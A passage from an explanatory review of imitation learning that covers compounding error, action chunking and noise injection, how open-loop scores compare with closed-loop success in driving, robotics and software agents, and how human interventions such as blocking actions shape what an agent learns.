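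Both worlds would be safe if the policy did nothing. In world A, the link between forward and sideways motion limits sideways deviations, but copying the demonstrator's forward behaviour cancels that link. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of such a system, random actions outperformed every trained policy. During training, ordinary behaviour cloning got steadily better at predicting the demonstrator's actions while its rollouts got worse.

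Many real systems, such as a pendulum balanced upright, are unstable without control. For these, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks with enough dimensions that the error grows like $2^T$, again up to a ceiling. This holds for every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary runs, even if its policies have memory or choose actions randomly.

Both results concern the worst case. They show that no method of the kind described can be safe on all such tasks, but a particular kitchen arm may be far from the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator's runs are stable and spread out enough around their usual path.

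### When action chunks and added noise help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common robotics practices can prevent this growth, under different conditions.

Action chunks help when the system is stable without feedback. The sideways deviation grew because the policy kept reacting to it wrongly. During a chunk the policy cannot react, so the system's own stability shrinks the deviation before the next observation. If the chunks are long enough and the learned policy would be stable in some plausible model of the system, the deviation over the whole run stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. The necessary chunk length depends only logarithmically on how sensitive the policy and the system are, so fairly short chunks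 can be enough.

Chunking limits the growth of errors only if the robot executes the chunk. A model that predicts eight actions but executes only one before observing again gets no such protection. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task by varying how many predicted actions a trained model executed. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. The method suits robot arms because many policies only choose target positions for the hand, and a separate, fast controller keeps the arm close to them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this kind of stability, chunking made performance much worse.

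If the system is unstable, the demonstrations have to change. Noise injection adds a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions, while the software records the action the demonstrator intended. The gripper drifts slightly off its path, and the recordings show how the demonstrator brings it back. For smooth systems that are stable with the demonstrator in control, Zhang and colleagues prove that with noise injection, the squared deviation grows at most in proportion to $T$ times the error on the training data. This is consistent with the $2^T$ result, which assumes recordings of undisturbed runs.

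About half the runs should be free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the normal path, and a policy trained only on them can be inaccurate on that path. The recordings should contain the intended actions, without the added noise. In one HalfCheetah experiment with noise of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, imitating the noisy actions failed badly, whereas imitating the intended ones improved the policy.

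In the same kind of simulation, noise injection did about as well as DAgger, but it needed only one session of data collection and didn't require running a half-trained policy. The demonstrator stays in control throughout, which avoids DAgger's awkward labelling. However, the injected noise makes the robot shake, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may be undesirable for very dexterous work.

### The case for plain behaviour cloning

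Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound made behaviour cloning look worse than it is. They study training with the logarithmic loss, which adds up $\log(1/p)$ over the steps of every demonstration, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. Developers of language models already use this loss. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

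$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest possible total reward. The length of the run does not appear. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound still holds, but $\epsilon$ can shrink as runs get longer, because a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the demonstrator's rule and training with the logarithmic loss uses that evidence. Foster and colleagues consider the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same on the policy's runs as on the demonstrator's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. Covariate shift therefore adds no extra factor. If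 every step carries a reward of up to 1, $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger when errors are recoverable.

Foster and colleagues assume that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own rule, and that they use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural network policies do. Under these conditions, they prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on behaviour cloning's dependence on run length across all tasks. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$, for interactive methods as well as behaviour cloning.

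In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised loss did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task where a model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly, because longer sequences required a more complicated demonstrator. The walker's actions are continuous, so exponential growth is not inevitable in such tasks. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the proof requires matching the demonstrator's action probabilities very closely, which is impossible for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions.

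Foster and colleagues trained each imitator with the same network architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's rule. A person at a kitchen counter is harder to imitate, because they may see the bowl from an angle the camera doesn't have or remember that the drawer sticks. The best available policy will then disagree with the person at some steps, however much data there is. When that remaining disagreement is measured step by step, the factor of $T$ can come back.

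Spencer and colleagues use this point to sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy can represent the demonstrator, and enough data drives the error towards zero. In the hard regime, the policy cannot represent the demonstrator and reaches states the demonstrator never visits. The error of behaviour cloning can then reach the full $T^2\epsilon$, and the learner needs further help from the demonstrator.

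The Goldilocks regime, as Spencer and colleagues call it, lies between the previous two. The policy cannot represent the demonstrator perfectly, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the policy reaches. If the policy reaches no state more than $C$ times as often as the demonstrator does, the excess cost of behaviour cloning is at most $C\mu T\epsilon$ or $T^2\epsilon$, whichever is smaller. In the 100-step example with $\mu = 1$ and $C = 20$, this bound is 2 lost steps. Training with a simulator can do better without further input from the demonstrator. The simulator shows which states the policy tends to reach, and the algorithm gives more weight to the demonstrations of those states.

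Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are of this middle kind. They also found that the benchmarks then in common use were all easy and plain behaviour cloning solved them well. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding error on a real road.

### Closing the loop during training

Closed-loop training exposes a policy to the consequences of its own actions while it is still learning. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey from NVIDIA, classifies these methods for self-driving cars by where the actions come from, what produces the environment's response, and the goal of the training.

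The actions can come from rollouts of the policy, as in DAgger, or from disturbed demonstrations, as in noise injection. Rollouts show the policy's own mistakes, but a weak policy may spend much of a run in unrecoverable situations. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, therefore uses only the states before the first infraction in each rollout. Each round, it runs the current policy once through the training scenes, then retrains from the original weights on all the samples collected so far.

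The environment's response can come from real roads, a conventional simulator or a learned model that predicts what happens next. For a policy that drives from camera images, a simulator has to render new images at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Replaying recorded traffic is simpler, but the other cars follow their recorded paths even when the policy cuts in front of them. *PerlAD* (2026) trains with a learned model in which the other traffic reacts, and its policy drove better as the share of reactive scenes increased. *CRAFT* (2026) gets most of its training signal from imagined alternatives to the policy's actions, which take little computation, and corrects them with results from true closed-loop rollouts.

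A policy can be trained to imitate an expert on the states it reaches itself, to maximise a reward, or to do both. *OPTED* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and that rendering makes each interaction computationally demanding. It therefore supervises the policy with a teacher that works without rendered images.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with how existing driving systems imitate an expert in closed loop. The expert offers too narrow a choice of paths and speeds, takes over too early or too late, and bases its actions on information that the policy cannot observe. The paper's method simulates short stretches of simplified motion to choose the expert's actions and when it takes over. On a benchmark of long routes, the method raised the driving score to 45, from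 22 for the model SimLingo. The gain was smaller in unfamiliar situations, where the success rate rose from 55% to 63%.

A badly chosen training target can also replace one compounding error with another. In closed loop, the original openpilot model's planned speed decays towards zero, somewhat like the car that keeps braking after one mistaken touch. A simple penalty for coming close to obstacles could make this worse, because the model can easily reduce the penalty by slowing down. *Lao Siji* therefore uses obstacle penalties to change only the sideways course of the planned path, and never sets speed targets that would slow the car.

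## Testing a policy on recordings and testing it in action

In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, the trained policies got steadily better at predicting the demonstrator's actions but performed worse in rollouts. A developer who looked only at the predictions would have concluded that the policies were improving. Many developers rely on predictions because a computer can check thousands of them without anyone supervising a robot.

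### What each test measures

An open-loop test scores a policy's outputs against recorded data. Suppose the person at the kitchen counter keeps five of the fifty demonstrations out of training. The test software gives the policy each image from those five runs, compares the predicted movement with the person's, and averages the differences. The next image comes from the recording, regardless of what the policy predicted. In a closed-loop test, the arm carries out the movements the policy predicts, on the real counter or in a simulator, and someone counts how often the bowl ends up in the drawer.

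These names describe the test, not the policy. An arm that follows the bowl by camera uses closed-loop control, but developers can still give it an open-loop test.

Closed-loop tests are slow and noisy. A success rate based on ten rollouts has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and reliably distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 300 rollouts of each policy. Rollouts are easier to run in a simulator, but the result then depends on how well the simulator matches reality. SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks, improves this match by carefully tuning the physics parameters and the images. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that SIMPLER's results correlate strongly with real-world performance, but extending a simulator to new tasks takes time and expertise.

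### From a good score to good behaviour

The case for trusting an open-loop score can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. A policy with a good score chooses good actions in the recorded situations.
2. The score weights each mistake according to its effect on the task.
3. When the policy acts for itself, it meets the same kinds of situation as the recordings contain.
4. Other people and machines behave as they did in the recordings, whatever the policy does.

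If all four premises hold, a policy with a good score should also behave well. The theory of compounding error gives a reason to doubt the third, but it doesn't establish how much the problem matters in practice. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar weaknesses in tests of self-driving cars, and adds that closed-loop results also depend on the low-level controller, the simulator and chance.

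If two policies lose equally from whatever a test on recordings leaves out, the test still ranks them correctly, even if it doesn't predict how well either will do in action. Researchers therefore usually score several policies both on recordings and in action, then calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the two orderings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the test on recordings measures error, where lower is better, the ideal value is −1.

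### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The traditional open-loop score for self-driving cars is displacement error, the average distance between the path the model plans and the path the human driver took. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 result in which a simple network matched the best displacement errors on a popular set of recordings. The network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road. Cars usually keep moving much as they were, so a model can stay close to the driver's path on average and still fail to respond to a pedestrian.

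Wang and colleagues collected published results for driving models that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score, which is not statistically significant. However, the correlation calculated from the seven pairs of figures in their paper is −0.14. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

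NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, also uses recordings but scores plans differently. The model receives real sensor data and plans the next four seconds of driving. Software then checks that plan against the recorded movements of the other traffic:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and $DAC$ whether it stays on the drivable area. $TTC$ measures whether it keeps a safe time gap before a possible collision, $C$ measures comfort, and $EP$ measures progress along the route. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Because $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply everything else, a serious violation can reduce the whole score to zero. Slow driving lowers the score much less. For example, a plan that scores 0.8 on progress and 1 on everything else still gets 11/12, or about 0.92.

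Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark. The model drives 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA, where other traffic reacts to it. Its driving score is

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_{ij},$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for one infraction. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score for that route by 0.60, and running a red light by 0.70. A car that finishes a route but does both gets 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

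Eight models had results on both benchmarks:

| Model | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

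The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90. NAVSIM addresses the premises about scoring because it accepts safe plans that differ from the human driver's and gives collisions far more weight than harmless detours. This probably explains much of the improvement over displacement error, although the two correlations come from different sets of models and different versions of the closed-loop scoring.

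SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It scores best of the eight on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but it falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution. A slightly slow car loses little in a four-second test, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and be penalized for driving too slowly. A cautious car also never has to negotiate its way into a gap in recorded traffic.

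This explanation doesn't fit the data very well. The driving scores in the table come from a version of the rules that reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit, so slow driving should have lowered SafeDrive's score less than the explanation implies. SafeDrive also has a better progress score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both moved ahead of it in the closed-loop test. Excessive caution around reactive traffic may still be the cause, but these figures cannot confirm it.

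With only eight models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation. Among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.60. The test is therefore better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones, and developers usually need that ranking. The models also differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Most driving scores come from a single evaluation, and Wang and colleagues note that repeating an evaluation can change the score by about 5 points.

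Wang and colleagues also found that a simpler formula, $NC \times DAC \times EP$, gives the same correlation of 0.90, as does adding $DAC$ and $EP$. They present this as a useful simplification, but it also suggests that eight models are too few to distinguish between reasonable formulas.

### An arm that never starts

With robots, researchers can measure both kinds of performance themselves instead of relying on published tables. Cowling (2026) did this in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, using a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and kept another 25 for testing. The study compared the open-loop scores of 82 checkpoints (saved versions of a policy) with the results of 930 real rollouts.

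The main open-loop score was the mean absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated joint positions:

$$\text{action error} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n,h,j}\left|\hat a_{nhj} - a_{nhj}\right|$$

The sum runs over $N$ recorded images, $J$ joints and the $H$ steps of the policy's execution horizon.

Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. The version of Diffusion Policy trained on unedited demonstrations had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

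In 96% of its rollouts, this policy never moved the arm from its resting position. The same failure ended 47% of the rollouts for SmolVLA, a small VLA, while two other policies, ACT and π0.5, always started moving. No recording contains this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The unedited recordings do begin with a short idle period, when holding still is correct. A policy that holds still therefore scores well on those images, and the recording then continues to the demonstrator's movement whatever the policy predicts. On the robot, holding still produces the same image again, so the policy makes the same prediction.

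Cutting the idle period from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Its open-loop scores got slightly worse, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the edited and unedited test recordings contained different images.

The reversed ranking has a confound, because Cowling scored each policy over its own execution horizon, which was 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. Actions further in the future are harder to predict, so Diffusion Policy had an easier test. Only SmolVLA and π0.5, which share a horizon, can be compared fairly. With 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. This pair shows a large difference in behaviour that the open-loop errors didn't reflect, more clearly than it shows a reversed ranking.

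Nearly all of that difference came from whether the arm started moving. Among the rollouts in which it did, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.81 in rollouts that started, but action error was only weakly related to whether the arm started (−0.18). The checkpoints were each trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, so part of the −0.81 correlation may reflect the amount of training data.

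The room was also darker during the rollouts than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, the Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in the dim light. So some of the failure comes from a change in the surroundings, which would have affected the policy even if its actions had no influence on what it saw. The study covers only one arm and one task, and another robot might fail in other ways. But it shows that a failure that ends most rollouts can be missing from the test data.

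Cowling suggests an additional test. Developers could give the policy images from the start of a recording, while the arm is still at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. They wouldn't need to run the robot, but they would have to think of this failure before they could test for it.

The training loss can also mislead when used as the open-loop score. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise added to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. During training, this loss on the held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have ended every run at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training.

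### Comparing policies of the same kind

Open-loop scores are more useful when the policies are similar. Waymo, the self-driving car company, found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow a power law as developers give one family of models more data and computing power. Wang and colleagues, who describe this result, add that the relation does not hold across different architectures.

This is probably because models in the same family share weaknesses. If none of them has trouble starting, it doesn't matter that the test can't detect that problem. Models from different families have different weaknesses, and the ones the test misses can outweigh the error it measures.

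Cowling's results partly support this. Within each kind of policy, lower action error correlated with more success, with coefficients from −0.23 to −0.88. But both improved as the number of demonstrations grew, and that number alone predicted success about as well as the error did. For ACT, the correlation was −0.88, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced about −0.89. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the error didn't usefully predict which would do better.

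### Scoring the moments that matter

Huang and colleagues propose Critical Interval MSE, a score that is meant to make mistakes count according to their effect. When a gripper moves a bottle, it can take a high or a low path without consequence, but a small error while grasping can ruin the attempt. Moving the bottle takes up more of the recording than grasping it, so an ordinary average of the errors mostly measures harmless differences.

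The new score counts only errors made during critical intervals, such as when the robot is grasping, inserting or aligning an object. An AI model marks these intervals in each demonstration. The software then smooths the policy's predictions as the robot would during a real run. It also tolerates small differences in timing, so closing the gripper a moment late doesn't count as a large error.

Huang and colleagues tested 27 checkpoints in simulation. The new score had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary mean squared error. Most of this improvement came from selecting the critical intervals, which alone brought the correlation to −0.78. For five checkpoints that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error would have selected a worse policy. The new score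 had a correlation of −0.70 and correctly identified the best checkpoint.

There is less evidence from real robots. Huang and colleagues compared four policies on each of four tasks. The new score ranked the policies perfectly when a robot poured water in unfamiliar rooms or with unfamiliar objects, but with only four policies, a random ranking would be perfect one time in 24. The results were less consistent when different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. For example, the correlation was +0.40 when the robot unplugged a device in an unfamiliar room. A policy that has learned one person's way of moving can score badly against another person's demonstrations even if it does the job equally well.

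The new score would also probably miss Cowling's motionless arm, because its critical intervals begin after the demonstrator has already moved.

*VRBench*, by contrast, doesn't compare actions with a demonstration at all. In this benchmark, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VRBench*, designed for general-purpose models that process images and text, the model receives three pictures of a simulated kitchen and an instruction. It writes out a complete plan of 36 positions for the robot's hand, including when to close and open the gripper. Software checks each stage of the plan, such as grasping a pan by its handle, and calculates whether the arm could follow the path without hitting anything. If a task has $m$ stages, its score is

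$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i\left(0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{C_i}{100}\,\frac{W_i}{100}\right),$$

where $r_i$ scores stage $i$ of the task, $C_i$ measures freedom from collisions and $W_i$ how closely the arm can follow the planned positions. All three run from 0 to 100. If the arm fails either check badly, only the 0.1 remains. A stage also scores zero if the plan has not completed the stages that must come before it.

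Chen and colleagues then ran six of their nine models in closed loop on the same 50 tasks. The model watched the run and gave instructions, while a fixed copy of π0.5 controlled the arm. The two rankings were identical, a rank correlation of 1.00:

| Model | VRBench score | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.60 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.82 | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.34 | 44% |
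| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.56 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.29 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.48 | 28% |

The match is impressive, but it was partly due to luck. With 50 tasks, a gap of four percentage points is only two tasks, and three of the five gaps between models ranked next to each other are that small. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first overall on VRBench, was not among the six. When one model succeeded at a task and another failed, the successful model had the higher score in 62% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

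The closed-loop results also depend heavily on π0.5. It solved 21 of the 50 tasks (42%) from the instruction alone, including 13 of the 14 that GPT-6 Luna completed. That was more than it solved when any of the three lowest-ranked models directed it. A good controller can therefore complete a task despite a poor plan. A good plan can also fail during execution. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.61 for placing a piece of cake in a mixing bowl, but the cake slipped out of the gripper during the run.

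On the same laptop, the open-loop test took about 1.7 minutes per task and the closed-loop test took about 17. VRBench is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test in closed loop, as long as nobody treats its score as a probability of success.

### Phones, websites and code

Open-loop tests can make a software agent look worse than it is, as well as better. In a test of an agent that operates a phone, for example, the agent receives a recorded screenshot and has to choose the action that a person chose. *MobiBench* (2025) found that phone tasks offer an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step, so a test that accepts only the recorded one marks many good choices as wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites a web agent whose success rate was 12% on recordings and 36% on live websites.

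Researchers have compared phone agents' open-loop scores with their success on AndroidWorld, a live test in which agents operate real apps. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on a standard set of recordings explained 47% of the variation in live success. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.66 between open-loop scores and live success across six models.

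Both groups tried to improve the test by changing the history the agent receives. A normal open-loop test supplies the recorded person's earlier actions. In these semi-online tests, the agent keeps its own earlier actions and reasoning while its actions match the recording, but the screenshots still come from the recording. Lu and colleagues' version ends at the first mismatch, and the share of variation explained rose to 93%. They developed this score together with their own agent, so it needs confirmation on other groups' models. Qu and colleagues' version replaces a mismatched action with the recorded one and continues. Its rank correlation was 0.77, up from 0.66, but with six models that gain is too small to mean much.

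*OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear positive relation between open-loop and live test results for agents that use desktop computers. Its open-loop test accepts several correct actions for a step, and its live test allowed only 15 steps. The short limit probably strengthened this relation, because it left agents little time to recover from mistakes. Recovery matters more in longer runs, and a test that returns the agent to the recorded path after every step cannot measure it.

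In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly recordings of programming agents stop being relevant. Some systems save money by switching between a small and a large language model during a task. Developers often evaluate such switches by combining logs from separate runs of each model, which assumes that the run would have continued as recorded after the switch. Gonuguntla instead recreated the files as they were partway through a run, switched models and let the new model continue. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

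After an early switch from the small model to the large one, only 3% of the remaining recorded steps came before the live run first differed from the recording. The steps after that point described situations that may never have arisen in the live run. The switch wasn't the only cause, because in the control the small model repeated only 27% of its own recorded steps. An early switch from the large model to the small one left 8% of the steps valid, compared with 74% in the control.

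Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether each run would solve its programming task. The predictions were right at least 97% of the time, but that figure means little because almost every run failed. In five cases, either the prediction was success or the live run succeeded, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks without switching, so the study is better evidence of how fast runs diverge than of how well logs rank good agents.

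Across these fields, better scoring can correct assumptions about which actions count as good and how much each mistake matters. The assumption that a policy will face the recorded situations is much harder to correct, because actions that differ from the recorded ones lead to situations nobody recorded.

### When a person adapts to the robot

The remaining premise, that others behave as they did in the recordings, is especially weak when a robot shares a home with someone. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) study robots that learn a household's routine and move objects before anyone asks. A recording of a person's usual morning doesn't show how they would react if the robot put a cereal bowl on the counter when they meant to use the dining table. They might carry it to the table, put it back in the cupboard or decide to eat at the counter.

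Patel and Chernova tested two existing methods, first against recorded routines and then in a simulated home. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the robot does many of the useful things it could do and few useless ones. One simulated user followed a script, skipping tasks the robot had already done and fetching misplaced objects. The other was a language model that decided whether to accept, undo or change what the robot had done.

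| Method | Recorded routines | Scripted user | User that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

Most of SLaTe-PRO's loss appears with the scripted user, who does not adapt to the robot. The robot's own mistakes are enough to make the household differ from the one in the recordings. STREAK loses a similar amount with the scripted user, and nearly all of its remaining performance when the user adapts. It creates so much extra work that the adapting user needs about 160% more actions than without a robot.

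Learning also contributed to the drop. Every five days, Patel and Chernova retrained each method on data that included the robot's own actions, so a bad habit could become part of the routine the method learned. Because both users were simulated, the results show that a method with a good open-loop score can do badly once users adapt to it, but not how much real people would adapt or how soon they would switch the robot off.

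Patel and Chernova's own method, which learns from whether the user keeps or reverses the robot's placements, saved the adapting user 17.7% of their usual actions. Leaving the robot's rejected actions out of the retraining data reduced the savings by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user. They suggest that the filtered data no longer resembled the household in which the robot had to work, which included its mistakes.

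## What an intervention is and how it changes what an agent learns

When Patel and Chernova's simulated user put a bowl back in the cupboard, it undid one of the robot's actions and changed the data for the robot's next round of training. Many interventions have both effects, and the effect on learning can be very different from what the supervisor intended.

### What a supervisor can change

An intervention is a change a supervisor makes to an agent's actions, observations or rewards, to the state of its environment, or to whether the agent runs.

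| What changes | At the drawer |
|---|---|
| Action | The person takes the joystick. |
| Observation | The person masks a confusing reflection in the camera image. |
| Reward | The person subtracts a point when the gripper scrapes the bowl. |
| State | The person moves the bowl back to the middle of the counter. |
| Running | The person presses the stop button. |

The table groups interventions by what the supervisor changes directly. Moving the bowl also changes the next camera image, but only because the bowl has moved. Some researchers use "intervention" more narrowly. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, treats it as one form of human input, alongside demonstrating the task and evaluating the agent's behaviour.

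Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe many interventions with a single device, the protocol program. They define an agent as a function that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. A protocol program has the same inputs and output, so it can take the agent's place, and it can consult both the agent and a person before it returns an action. A program for blocking dangerous actions works like this:

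1. The program passes the current state and reward to the agent, which proposes an action.
2. If the person has no objection, the program sends the action to the environment.
3. If the person objects, the program sends nothing. It gives the agent a penalty, reports the same state again and waits for another proposal.

In their example, an agent crosses a grid with pits of lava. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for falling into the lava. When the agent tries to step into a pit, it stays where it is and receives a penalty of at least 200. The agent gets no signal that a person was involved, so its data look as if it had touched a wall that carries the same penalty.

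Other protocol programs change the reward or the reported state, or several of these at once. One keeps the agent in a simulator until the person says it is ready for the real environment. The scheme doesn't cover moving the bowl by hand, because a protocol program controls only what passes between agent and environment. The program also uses no knowledge of how the agent learns, so it works with any agent but can't tailor its advice to what a particular agent hasn't learned.

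The person doesn't need to know exactly how good each action is. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the person's estimate $Q_H$ is always within $\beta$ of this value, and the program blocks every action for which

$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta.$$

The best action always remains available, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and every other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. By similar reasoning, any action that remains available is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one. Abel and colleagues state this limit for the agent's whole future, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that chooses an action that much worse at every step can lose $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or $40\beta$ if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

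They tested blocking in a simplified version of Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A program did the blocking in place of a person. By the end of training, after 400,000 actions, an agent without blocking performed nearly as well as the blocked one, but its total reward over training was about five times worse. In a simulated taxi task, blocking the agent from trying to drop the passenger in the wrong place also sped up learning, because the agent no longer explored the many situations that follow from that mistake.

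### Open-loop and closed-loop intervention

An intervention is open-loop if the supervisor fixes its content and timing beforehand. Examples are a set curriculum of easy tasks followed by hard ones and a reset of the counter every ten minutes. An intervention is closed-loop if its content or timing depends on what the agent does. Examples are taking the joystick when the arm fumbles and moving on to harder tasks only once the agent succeeds at easier ones.

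The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control theory, where they describe how a controller acts on a machine. Here the supervisor is the controller, and the agent and its environment together are the machine. Research on machine teaching, which studies how to choose examples for a learner, already uses similar ideas. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (2018) treats the learner as the controlled system, its current model as the state and the training data as the control input. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) compares a teacher that sees the learner's current hypothesis at every step with one that knows only the initial hypothesis. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses "closed-loop" for a teacher that tests a human learner and chooses the next lesson based on the answers.

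As in control, planning ahead works well when the learner is predictable. In the optimal control study, the learner followed a known update rule. In three cases, planning the whole teaching sequence brought it to the target model in 151, 153 and 259 examples, while always picking the example with the best immediate effect took 219, 241 and 310.

Content and timing can come apart. *Q-OIL* (2026) represents a supervisor by a gate $g$, the probability of stepping in, and a policy $\pi_h$ for what the person then does. If $\tau$ is the recent history, the executed action follows

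$$\pi'(a \mid s,\tau) = g(\tau)\,\pi_h(a \mid \tau) + (1-g(\tau))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

An intervention is closed-loop if either its timing or its content depends on what the agent does. A stop button always does the same thing, but a person presses it in response to the agent. An engineer who corrects the agent's mistakes every Friday works on a fixed schedule, but the corrections depend on what the agent got wrong that week.

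Closed-loop intervention doesn't always help. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests a learned controller that overrides a tool-using language-model agent. Without a rule to limit interventions, the controller's intervention rate reached 93% and the agent's overall score fell by 0.07. With the rule, the rate was 23% and the score rose by 0.03. The experiments didn't settle whether the learned controller was better than a fixed-action schedule that intervened about as often.

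A safety filter checks every action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. It counts as closed-loop even though its rule stays the same however much the agent learns, like the frozen policy that follows the bowl by camera. A second, slower loop stays open unless someone revises the filter after seeing how the agent has changed. A sensor that halts the arm whenever a visitor walks in fits neither the open-loop nor the closed-loop label well, like the boiler with a frost sensor.

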